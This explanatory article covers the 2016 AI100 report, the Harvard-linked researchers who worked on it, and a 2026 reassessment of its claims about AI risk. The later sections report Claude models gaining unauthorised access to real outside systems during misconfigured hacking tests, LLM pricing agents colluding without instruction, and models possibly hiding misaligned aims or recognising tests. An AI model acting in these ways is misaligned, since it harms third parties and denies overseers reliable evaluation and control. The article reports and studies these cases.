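# Harvard researchers and the 2016 AI100 report "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030"

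## How was the 2016 report made, and what did the Harvard researchers do?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project that tracks the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people. About every five years it recruits a new group of experts to write a report. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), forecast how AI might change daily life in a typical North American city over the following fifteen years. A second report followed in 2021 and a third in November 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

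Three computer scientists with ties to Harvard took part in the first report. Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired the Standing Committee, which oversees AI100, frames each report and recruits its authors. David Parkes, also of Harvard, sat on the Study Panel, the group of 17 that wrote the text. Milind Tambe was also on the panel, but he was then a professor at the University of Southern California (USC) and moved to Harvard in 2019. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the panel.

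### From a 2008 panel to a hundred-year study

Grosz, Parkes, Tambe and Stone had already worked on these questions together. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a one-year study of where AI might lead in the long run. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists all four researchers among the study's 25 members.

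The members split into three groups. David McAllester led one on the pace of progress and the fear of losing control of intelligent machines, and David Waltz led another on law and ethics. Tambe chaired the third, on potentially disruptive advances, which concentrated on the nearer term. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that Tambe's group proposed more research on protecting privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly, and on defences against malicious software that learns about its victims. They also reported that the members as a whole doubted that AI would escape human control on a large scale, or that computers would soon begin designing ever more intelligent computers. The members still wanted more research on checking in advance how complex systems will behave.

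After months of emails and phone calls, many of the members met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 2009. AAAI's captioned photograph of the attendees includes Parkes and Tambe but not Grosz. That July, Parkes and Tambe were among six panelists who presented the findings at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

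Horvitz came away thinking that one study could not settle so many questions. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, which accepted it that June. In his founding memo, *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that a university would be the most stable home for work on that timescale. Nanowerk (2016) reported that he and Mary Horvitz created the endowment that pays for the programme. The money is meant to last as long as Stanford does. The project launched in December 2014. Early coverage, such as Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015), described a plan for standing committees, study panels and a digital archive that would renew themselves over time.

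### The committee and its charge

Under Horvitz's memo, the Standing Committee, whose membership rotates, would recruit a Study Panel every five years and publicise the results. It could also set the panel's terms of reference. The panel would have about a year to assess the state of AI and write its report.

Grosz served on the first committee with Horvitz, Russ Altman (Stanford's faculty director for the project), Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, Deirdre Mulligan and Yoav Shoham. Four of the seven had served on the AAAI panel, as had five of the 17 people who later wrote the report. The panel had discussed the more alarming predictions about AI a few years earlier and had mostly come away unconvinced.

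The committee expected to have several years to find a topic and recruit authors. But Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, a column for a computing magazine, that within a few months AI was entering daily life and attracting public attention so quickly that the committee drew up a much shorter schedule.

Horvitz's memo had listed 18 possible subjects, from privacy and criminal uses of AI to the philosophy of mind, with a separate entry on loss of control. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 talk to AI researchers, Grosz listed domains that might give a report its focus, among them healthcare, education, work, sustainability, and public safety and defence. She also gave her audience exercises. One group had to think of a harmful or even catastrophic outcome of deployed AI systems, and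 ways the field could make it less likely.

The committee chose to focus on AI in North American cities in 2030. It had also considered a survey of the whole field, a close study of one technology such as machine learning, and a close study of one area of use such as transportation. Grosz told The Daily Texan that the members wanted to avoid isolated topics and to set the technology "in the world because that's where you really see the impact happening". A city suited that purpose because many kinds of AI would affect the same people there. The report covered only North America because the panel did not have time to do justice to the variety of cities around the world. The focus on city life also excluded military uses, and that exclusion later drew criticism.

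The committee put its instructions in writing in August 2015. Grosz is the first of seven authors on the document, which consists of the whole committee's charge to the panel. It asked the panel to

- identify advances in AI that might come within 15 years, and their likely influence on daily life in cities;
- specify the scientific, engineering, legal and policy work that those advances would need;
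- consider what people could do to steer the results toward the good of society;
- deliberate on the problems of design, ethics and policy that the advances would raise.

The panel was also asked to show how the branches of AI depend on one another. Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015) warned in the abstract of *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* that surprises were likely, including AI abilities that nobody had anticipated. Loss of control, which had its own entry in Horvitz's memo, appears neither in that abstract nor in Grosz and Stone's 2018 summary of the charge. The panel was free to discuss loss of control, and did. But the panel was asked about city life up to 2030, so it had little reason to spend many pages on machines that might exist later.

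### Writing the report

The committee recruited Stone in the summer of 2015 and chose the rest of the panel with him. Thirteen of the 17 members, including Stone, worked at universities. The other four came from Microsoft Research, the Allen Institute for AI, the robot maker Rethink Robotics and X, the research laboratory that began inside Google. Most of the panel members were AI researchers, and a few specialized in law, economics and policy. Grosz and Stone acknowledged in 2018 that the panel was less varied in geography and discipline than they had wanted because it was put together in haste.

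The members began work in mid-autumn 2015 with a series of online sessions. They had no earlier report to follow, so they used the sessions to choose the parts of city life where AI seemed likely to matter most by 2030. They settled on eight: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. In February 2016 they met in person at AAAI's annual conference and spent a full day drafting sections, which they then revised several times to make them readable for the general public.

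According to Grosz and Stone, the members also deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, a decision that affects everything in the report about risk. They wanted a sober assessment from people at the centre of the field, and they judged for themselves which views were excessive.

The outline was settled by June, when the panel released a short preview for a meeting on AI that Stanford held with the White House. The abstract of that preview, *Interim Executive Summary of Study Panel Report* (Stone 2016), already contains the eight domains and the main difficulty in each, in nearly the same words as the final report. The members could therefore use their last in-person meeting, at the IJCAI conference in July, to choose the main messages, which appear in the margins of the published report.

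In their column, Grosz and Stone place that last meeting at the 2017 conference. This must be a slip, because the report had been public for ten months by July 2017. In her CV, Grosz lists papers from the 2016 conference in New York and an award lecture she gave there that July.

Grosz, Stone and Altman (2016) sent colleagues the executive summary and overview under embargo and scheduled the full release for 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 31 August 2016. The work had taken about ten months from the first online sessions to publication. Marc Airhart, who wrote about the report for the University of Texas, put its length at 28,000 words. Readers with less time can read the executive summary or the five-page overview instead of the full text.

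### Grosz, Parkes and Tambe

Grosz had the most visible role of the three. She studies how computers can take part in conversation and work with people in teams. She spent 13 years at the research institute SRI International before joining Harvard in 1986, and she has been professor emerita there since 2024. She was president of AAAI from 1993 to 1995. According to her CV, she chaired the Standing Committee from 2015 to 2018 and remained a member until 2019. The committee's current chair is Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another member of the 2008–09 panel.

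Grosz's part in the report went beyond the charge. In their acknowledgments, the panelists thanked the whole Standing Committee for "valuable input" and singled out Grosz for "the unenviable role of mediating between two large, very passionate committees", evidently the Standing Committee and the panel. So the Standing Committee, which had set the panel's task, kept some influence over the report, much of it through Grosz. The panelists did not say what the two committees had disagreed about. There is no evidence that Grosz wrote any of the text, and in 2018 she and Stone named the panel members as its authors.

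She also knew several of those authors well. Ece Kamar, the panelist from Microsoft Research, had completed a doctorate under her in 2010. She and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University had developed a theory of how groups form and carry out shared plans. She had taught tutorials with Tambe on teams of cooperating programs, and in 2007 they and others published a paper on applying Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to mixed teams of humans and machines. These ties may have made the mediating easier, and they show that the committee recruited from a small circle.

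Parkes works on mechanism design, the design of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome. He was a Harvard professor when he served on the panel, and in 2023 he became dean of Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences. The school's 2016 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in 2030*, includes a photograph of Grosz and quotations from her and Stone but does not mention Parkes.

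Tambe studies how many agents, human or artificial, act together or against one another, and applies this work to public safety, health and conservation. He is now a professor of computer science at Harvard, where he has directed the Center for Research on Computation and Society. The 2016 report lists him at USC, so he was not one of its Harvard contributors.

EconCS, short for economics and computer science, is the study of systems whose participants have interests of their own, such as the bidders in an online auction. It is also the name of a research group at Harvard. Parkes belongs to both the field and the group. Tambe's work on games between attackers and defenders falls within the field, but in 2016 he was at USC, and at Harvard he has led a separate group, Teamcore, which he brought with him. Grosz is less closely connected to EconCS. Her CV lists no position in the group, though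 she has written with Parkes, and in 2000 she published a paper on using an auction to help a team plan its work. The 2016 report was not a project of the EconCS group, and only one of its 17 authors was then at Harvard.

Parkes's and Tambe's individual contributions to the text are unknown. The official citation for *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) lists all 17 panelists, with Stone first and the rest in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't indicate how much work each person did. The panel put no names on individual sections. Subject matter is also a weak guide because several panelists had overlapping expertise. A paragraph on game theory, for example, could have come from Parkes, Tambe, Kraus or Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia.

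## Where do the research fields of Parkes and Tambe appear in the report?

The report's survey of AI research has a paragraph on Parkes's field. Tambe's work appears in two of the sections on city life, those on public safety and low-resource communities.

Other panelists shared these interests, so we can't tell from the passages who wrote them. Leyton-Brown studies auctions and other problems that involve both economics and computer science, and he wrote a textbook on multi-agent systems with Yoav Shoham of the Standing Committee. Kraus took part in field tests of the kind of security scheduling that Tambe's group developed.

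### Mechanism design and honest bids

The AI100 panel listed 11 active areas of AI research, among them "algorithmic game theory and computational social choice". Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Social choice studies how to combine many people's rankings of options into one decision. The report's paragraph on this area also covers prediction markets, poker and mechanism design, which the panel described as a search for systems where people report their information truthfully.

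A second-price auction is the standard example. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, as Brown University's lecture note *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) explains. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben. If both bid honestly, Ann wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead.

Neither can do better by misreporting their value. Ann would still pay 7 if she bid 8 or 20, because Ben's bid sets her price. If she bid less than 7, she would lose the painting and her gain of 3. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something he values at 7. The same reasoning works for any pair of values and any bid by the rival. Game theorists therefore call honest bidding a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do.

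In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays her own bid, so Ann would gain nothing by bidding her true value of 10. She has to bid less, and how much less depends on her guess about Ben. If each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, the best bid for each is half of their own value, so Ann bids 5 and Ben bids 3.5. Under the second-price rule, neither has to guess about the other.

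Computer science becomes relevant when there are many possible choices. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, and 20 items can form more than a million bundles. Nobody can value them all, and the best way to divide the items can be very hard to compute. Much of Parkes's research is about how to learn enough about what people want without asking them everything.

### Security games and airport screening

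In the public safety section, the AI100 panel predicted that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Coast Guard and other security agencies would rely more on AI, and cited Tambe's 2011 book *Security and Game Theory* in a footnote. The book treats the protection of a place as a game between a defender and an attacker, but the panel did not explain this method.

The defender in a security game has too few guards to cover every target and must choose a schedule before the attacker acts. The attacker can watch for weeks and learn how often each target has a guard, but cannot know where the guards will be on a given day. In an example with one guard and two targets, attacking the first target is worth 4 to the attacker if it is unguarded, attacking the second is worth 2 if it is unguarded, and attacking a guarded target is worth nothing.

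The attacker can take 2 at the second target if the guard always stands at the first, and 4 at the first if the guard always stands at the second. Tossing a coin each morning is no better than always guarding the first target, since the attacker can go there and expect half of 4, which is 2. The defender does best with weighted odds. If the guard is at the first target with probability *p*, the attacker can expect 4(1 − *p*) there and 2*p* at the second. When *p* is 2/3, the attacker can expect only 4/3 at either target. Any other odds would let the attacker expect more than that at one of them.

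Security agencies used this method well before the panel met. According to Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*, Tambe's group installed a system called ARMOR at the airport in 2007. In *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), Kraus described later systems that produced random schedules for US air marshals and for Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and Los Angeles.

It was harder to show that the schedules worked. Attacks are rare, so a year without one proves little, and Kraus called evaluation in the field a major open challenge. To address it, she and her colleagues ran what she described as the largest field evaluation of security games, by length and number of officers, on the Los Angeles Metro. She also reported that defenders did better when the model allowed for attackers who do not reason perfectly.

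The public safety section also describes the Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution (DARMS), a TSA project to redesign airport security nationwide. It was meant to tailor each passenger's screening to their risk category and flight. The panel added that the TSA eventually hoped to check people as they walked through a tunnel.

Tambe's group worked on part of DARMS. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha et al., 2016), which Tambe co-wrote, described "joint work with the TSA" that covered only passenger screening. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, paid for the research. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference where the panel met to draft its report. In its passage on DARMS, the panel cited testimony by the TSA's head, Peter Neffenger, but did not mention that one of its members had worked on the project.

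The group extended the guard example to a checkpoint, where the staff must process every passenger and can combine several machines. In a small case from the paper, nine passengers share two machines that can each screen six people. The machines can do 12 screenings in total, so at most three passengers can go through both. The screener sets the odds of the stricter check for each type of passenger. The attacker knows those odds and chooses a time, a type of passenger to pose as and a weapon. The screener tries to minimize the expected damage from the attacker's most harmful choice.

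With many flights, there are too many possible assignments for a computer to list, so the group devised a faster method that works with averages. In simulations, screening passengers by both flight and risk level protected them better than screening by risk level alone or screening everyone the same way. But Brown and colleagues generated the stakes in those simulations at random, so the results show that the method can solve such problems but don't show that it would stop more attackers at a real airport. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a survey of similar projects, researchers later tested these screening games with real airport data.

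### Choosing peer leaders to prevent HIV

The passage on low-resource communities concerns more than 5,000 homeless young people in Los Angeles. Many of them distrust authority, so the AI100 panel suggested that AI might help choose peer leaders who could pass on health information, such as how to avoid spreading HIV. The footnote cites a news article on the website of Tambe's group, Teamcore. This is the report's closest link to any of the Harvard researchers' work.

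The task is an example of influence maximization, the problem of choosing a few people in a social network so that a message starting with them reaches as many others as possible. The most popular people may not be the best choice, because they often have the same friends. Suppose the two most popular people at a drop-in centre have five friends each, not counting each other, and share four of them. If they both tell all their friends, the message reaches six people. If one of them is instead paired with someone who has only three friends, none of them shared, it reaches eight.

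Which pair is better depends on how reliably the message gets through. If each leader has a 50% chance of persuading each friend, both pairs would persuade four friends on average. If the chance is lower, the popular pair does better, because the friends they share have two chances to hear the message. Nobody knows the true probability in a real group of homeless young people, so a useful method has to choose leaders who would do well across a wide range of probabilities.

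When the report came out, there was little evidence from the field. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (2016) describes a small pilot after which nearly 20% more young people reported a recent HIV test. The pilot had no comparison group, so the rise could have had other causes.

A larger trial began that September. Rice, Wilder and colleagues, including Tambe, reported it in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (2021). It enrolled 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres in Los Angeles. Each centre took part three times, at least six months apart, with mostly new clients in each round. In one round an algorithm called CHANGE selected the peer leaders, in another the researchers chose the most popular people as leaders, and in the remaining round they only observed.

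CHANGE can work without a full map of friendships. It picks a young person at random for an interview, then one of that person's friends, and repeats this until it has covered about a fifth of the group. It then selects leaders who would spread the message well whether the chance of passing it on is high or low. Because the method is designed for only half of those invited turning up, it selects leaders in several rounds and takes account of who has already come.

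In both rounds with peer leaders, the researchers aimed to train a fifth of the group. The leaders had about four hours of training and seven weeks of short follow-up meetings. The researchers asked them to promote condom use and regular HIV testing. The table gives the share of participants who reported each behaviour.

| How the leaders were chosen | Participants at start | Anal sex without a condom in past month: start, 1 month, 3 months | HIV test in past six months: start, 1 month, 3 months |
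|---|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm | 253 | 27%, 18%, 18% | 74%, 82%, 75% |
| By popularity | 209 | 33%, 35%, 24% | 67%, 80%, 74% |
| No leaders | 251 | 22%, 21%, 24% | 72%, 81%, 83% |

The main success was in reducing anal sex without a condom. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Rice and colleagues estimated that the odds of it fell by a third at each follow-up in the algorithm's group, relative to the group without leaders. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from a fall of 5% to one of 54%. The p-value for this result is below 0.001 in the abstract but 0.03 in the results section, which is much weaker evidence.

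The group with leaders chosen by the algorithm improved more in the first month than the group with leaders chosen by popularity, but by the third month the share reporting the behaviour had fallen by about ten percentage points in both. These figures support the claim that the algorithm's leaders had a faster effect, which is narrower than the authors' conclusion that they were better leaders. Speed still matters, because it can prevent infections and because many homeless young people soon move on.

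HIV testing, the outcome that had improved in the pilot, rose no more in the algorithm's group than in the group without peer leaders. Testing did rise among the peer leaders.

The trial also had weaknesses that the researchers acknowledged. They did not assign people to groups at random, they relied on self-reports, and they lost touch with about four in ten participants by the third month. There were also only nine separate networks, three for each approach, so unusual participants at one centre could have affected the comparison.

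Tambe has since applied the same kind of reasoning to finding people who already have HIV. In *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (2025), Davin Choo, Tambe and colleagues studied how health workers should choose whom to test next. The workers move from people they have already tested to those people's contacts. Each result changes the estimated risk for the next contacts, and the aim is to find infected people as early as possible so they can start treatment.

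### People, firms and the agents acting for them

In the paragraph on game theory, the AI100 panel also wrote that systems must handle "potentially misaligned incentives" among people, firms and "automated AI-based agents representing them". The point about agents has become more relevant since 2016. The participants' interests can conflict even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants.

For example, researchers have had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, set prices for competing sellers. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, the models arrived at prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. These higher prices benefit each seller at the customers' expense.

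Parkes has studied agents that act for individuals. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), he and his co-authors used language models to report people's preferences to systems that allocate things such as university course places. They found that this improved the allocation and required less effort from participants, but they recommended careful study before anyone uses it.

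Parkes also returned to the second-price auction in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The researchers tested whether language models could stand in for people when economists try out new auctions. They gave five models a value for an item, told them to maximise their expected profit and compared the models' bids with results from earlier experiments on people.

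Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in a second-price auction, but people often bid more. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too much, as people do. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid the true value. Like people, the three larger models without extended reasoning had more trouble with ordinary sealed-bid auctions than with second-price ones. Shah and colleagues therefore recommended using such models to compare auction formats, but not to predict how far people will stray from the best bid or in which direction. All five models are well behind the best of late 2026.

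Parkes and Tambe also co-wrote *LLM Active Alignment* (2026), which approaches the alignment of language models through the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can gain by changing strategy alone.

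## What did the report conclude about AI risk, and how do its reasons stand in 2026?

The AI100 panel concluded that AI posed no imminent danger to humanity, and that most of its risks up to 2030 would come from how people designed and used it. It made four claims about the danger from AI itself, and some are much stronger than others.

| Claim | Page | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| There is "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" | 4 | The near term |
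| No machine has "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and none is likely to have them soon | 4 | 2016 and the near future |
| No "race of superhuman robots" is on the horizon "or probably even possible" | 6 | No limit |
| AI systems are unlikely to choose on their own to harm people, though people can use them to do harm | 10 | The near term |

Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 could accept every claim in the table except the one about superhuman robots, which has no time limit. The panel gave no argument for that claim. It appears in a passage that contrasts real AI with films, so the panelists may have meant only fictional robot armies. If they meant any machine that surpasses people, the claim is much harder to defend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later objected to it.

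The claim also fits poorly with the panel's own account of intelligence. On page 12 the panelists wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. If that is right, there is no obvious reason machines should stop at the human level.

### The argument from specialised AI

The panel's main reason for calm was that AI in 2016 was specialised. Each system did one job, and each new application took years of research and "careful, unique construction" (page 4). The panelists knew of no general-purpose AI, a single system that can do many kinds of task (page 7).

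*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* does not explain why specialisation makes AI safer, but the connection is easy to see. A program that can only play Go cannot deceive its owners or break into a bank. And if engineers have to build each ability separately, they have time to notice a dangerous one before they finish it.

Grosz and Stone repeated the point in their 2018 column, where they wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". As an example, they said that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms. People can do both, so they tend to assume that a machine that can do one can nearly do the other. Grosz and Stone thought this assumption led the public to overestimate AI.

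This premise no longer holds. The leading AI models of 2026 are general-purpose, and the same model can write software, draft a contract and work on an open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians learned with the help of Fable, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, that a long-standing conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions, a result Terence Tao discusses in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, though specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

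In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also did significant engineering work inside AI companies, according to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems and their risks.

Two other expectations partly explain the mistake. The panelists thought researchers would run into the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone and return to some older methods (page 17). Deep learning is the technique behind today's general-purpose models. The panelists also expected people to concentrate on work that machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression" (page 42), but machines now do a good deal of both.

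### Gradual progress and machines with goals

The panel's second reason was that it expected AI to advance gradually. New techniques would build on existing ones, which would make it easier for society to adapt (page 42). But the panel added that small improvements in methods, computing power or data can occasionally produce "game-changing applications".

Today's models developed from earlier ones, generation by generation, but steady improvement in a technique does not guarantee steady or predictable change in what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Gradual progress also helps only if people can measure it and respond in time. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident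 limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

The panel's 2016 observation that no machine had "self-sustaining long-term goals" or intentions of its own has held up better. An agent in 2026 can pursue a goal for a day or more, but a person has usually assigned the goal, and the agent stops when the task is over.

It has become much harder to check, though. Researchers use the word misalignment for cases where an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A capable model might hide such aims during testing, so Anthropic had to argue at length for something that the 2016 panel could take for granted. The company judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment that was widespread in their behaviour and that it had not detected. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, and tests of the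 models themselves. It also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If such misalignment does exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

There is now more direct evidence on the panel's claim about harmful choices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which, during tests of hacking ability, the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had set up the tests incorrectly and it was able to reach the internet. After finding the fourth case, the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious.

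These incidents do not show that a model decided to hurt anyone, since Claude had been told that the targets were not real. People disagree about how far the misconfiguration excuses the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a critic's complaints about the company, including that it had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and had later backed away from the letter.

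The panel's sentence on page 10 covers machines that choose to cause harm and people who use machines to cause it. The four incidents fit neither case. Nobody wanted Claude to enter those systems, and Claude may not have understood that they were real. The more an agent can do without supervision, the more damage this kind of accident can cause.

### Why METR still judged the risk to be low

The panel's conclusion could still be true even though its main premise failed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was indeed low as of July 2026.

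They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They called their own review relatively lightweight. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

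The panel and METR both judged the danger to be low, a decade apart, but for different reasons. The panelists thought a dangerous system would need a kind of AI that did not exist. That kind of AI now exists, and METR's reviewers judged the danger to be low because it was not yet capable enough. That reason is less durable, because AI companies are spending heavily to make their models more capable.

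The margin already shows signs of shrinking. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, according to a security blogger's summary of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Another concern is that AI could speed up AI research. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 had doubted that computers would soon design ever more intelligent computers. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

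Cotra wrote that some researchers and company leaders consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. They would no longer accept the panel's statement that there is no cause for concern. The narrower claim, that AI was not an imminent threat in 2016, has held up so far.

### Bias, surveillance, liability and work

The panel gave far more space to harms that were already visible or seemed likely by 2030, and bias was one of the main ones. An AI system trained on records of past decisions can learn the prejudices in them. Removing race from the data may not help, because a postal code can reveal much the same information (page 46). The panel also noted that some speech recognition systems worked poorly for women and people with accents (page 43).

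The panelists were still hopeful about bias. They pointed out that human decisions are biased too, and argued that a carefully designed system could do better when deciding who gets a loan or goes to jail, partly because people can inspect a program more easily than a human mind (page 36). That reason was more plausible for the specialised systems of 2016 than for today's general-purpose models, because developers still struggle to find out whether these models have hidden aims.

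According to the panel, city cameras mostly helped police solve crimes afterwards, because nobody had time to watch all the video as it came in. AI can watch the video live, which could help prevent crimes and expose police misconduct, but could also make surveillance much more widespread and intrusive (pages 36–37). Programs that predict who will commit a crime might lead police to target innocent people. In the section on entertainment, the panel said media companies could become "Big Brothers" that control the ideas each person sees (page 41).

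The panel also worried about unequal access. Someone with good translation software can learn from material in many languages, so people without it fall behind. It also noted that a few large companies held much of the expertise and data (page 43).

The report's discussion of legal liability has aged especially well. In civil cases, American courts generally award compensation only for harm that someone could have foreseen, but AI can behave in ways its designers did not expect. A court might blame whichever person was closest to the event, or hold nobody responsible and leave the victim to bear the cost (page 46). Criminal law is even harder to apply because it usually requires intent (page 47). The four Claude incidents raise this problem because the models' actions might well have been crimes if a person had knowingly done the same, but no person intended them.

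The panel's most far-reaching forecast was about work. In the near term, the panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs, and thought it "highly unlikely" that AI would take every job within a generation (pages 38–39). In the long run, however, it thought most people's labour might no longer pay for an acceptable standard of living, and that without new policies the gains could go to a small group at the top. The panel suggested education and retraining at first, and later perhaps better public services or a guaranteed basic income.

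This forecast could come true without general-purpose AI, because many specialised systems could take over one occupation after another. General-purpose models could make it come true sooner, because a single model can do parts of many occupations at once.

### The policy recommendations

The panel made three recommendations to policymakers (pages 43–44):

- Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI. Officials without it might block a useful product, or approve a risky one because they had to take the industry's word for it.
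- Governments should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. The panel was concerned that laws on computer fraud and copyright might deter academics and journalists from taking commercial systems apart to examine them.
- Public and private funders should pay for more research on AI's effects on society, by teams from several disciplines.

The problem behind the second recommendation remains in 2026. METR's reviewers could examine only what Anthropic chose to show them. Cotra also pointed out that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

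The panel opposed regulating "AI" in general (page 48). It argued that AI has no clear definition, and that the risks of a medical device have little in common with those of a trading program. American agencies already regulated AI by sector, with the Food and Drug Administration responsible for medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration for drones. The panel wanted these agencies to adapt their rules.

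"Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" also recommended rules that set broad goals and required openness, backed by real enforcement. It cited a study of privacy law by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who was a member of AI100's Standing Committee. They found that detailed rules in Spain and France led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, where the goals were vaguer but companies had to be more open, firms hired privacy specialists and took more responsibility themselves (pages 48–49).

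The case for regulating by sector is still strong where the danger depends on how AI is used. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, which may give medical advice, trade shares and write software. Some dangers also arise before a model is used in any sector. The Claude incidents happened during testing, so a regulator of hospitals or banks would have had no reason to examine the model beforehand. The panel argued against general rules partly on the premise that each AI system has its own narrow purpose, which was also a premise of its argument about risk.

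The panelists also warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow its development or drive it underground, and so hold back work on making it safe (page 5). This could still happen if governments pass badly designed laws. But concern about AI can also prompt safety work. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. The companies made those decisions themselves, so they are weak evidence of how a legal restriction would work.

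### Self-driving cars as a test of the panel's forecasts

Self-driving cars were the panel's leading example of rapid progress. The panel predicted that they would "soon be commonplace" and would drive better than people (page 7). It expected city residents to own fewer cars and live further from work as a result, and traffic jams to become obsolete (pages 6–7). It also cited an outside forecast that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020 (page 20).

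The prediction about safety looks accurate. When the panel wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.5 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had passed 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported the company's own finding that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers in similar conditions.

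An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such figures call for caution. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to the current system.

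The panel was too optimistic about how quickly self-driving cars would spread. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, and Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it operates in 13 areas of the United States. That averages about 5,500 rides a day in each area, far too few to end traffic jams or change where people live. The panel's forecast runs to 2030, so some time remains, but the prediction from outside the panel that the cars would be widely used by 2020 was wrong.

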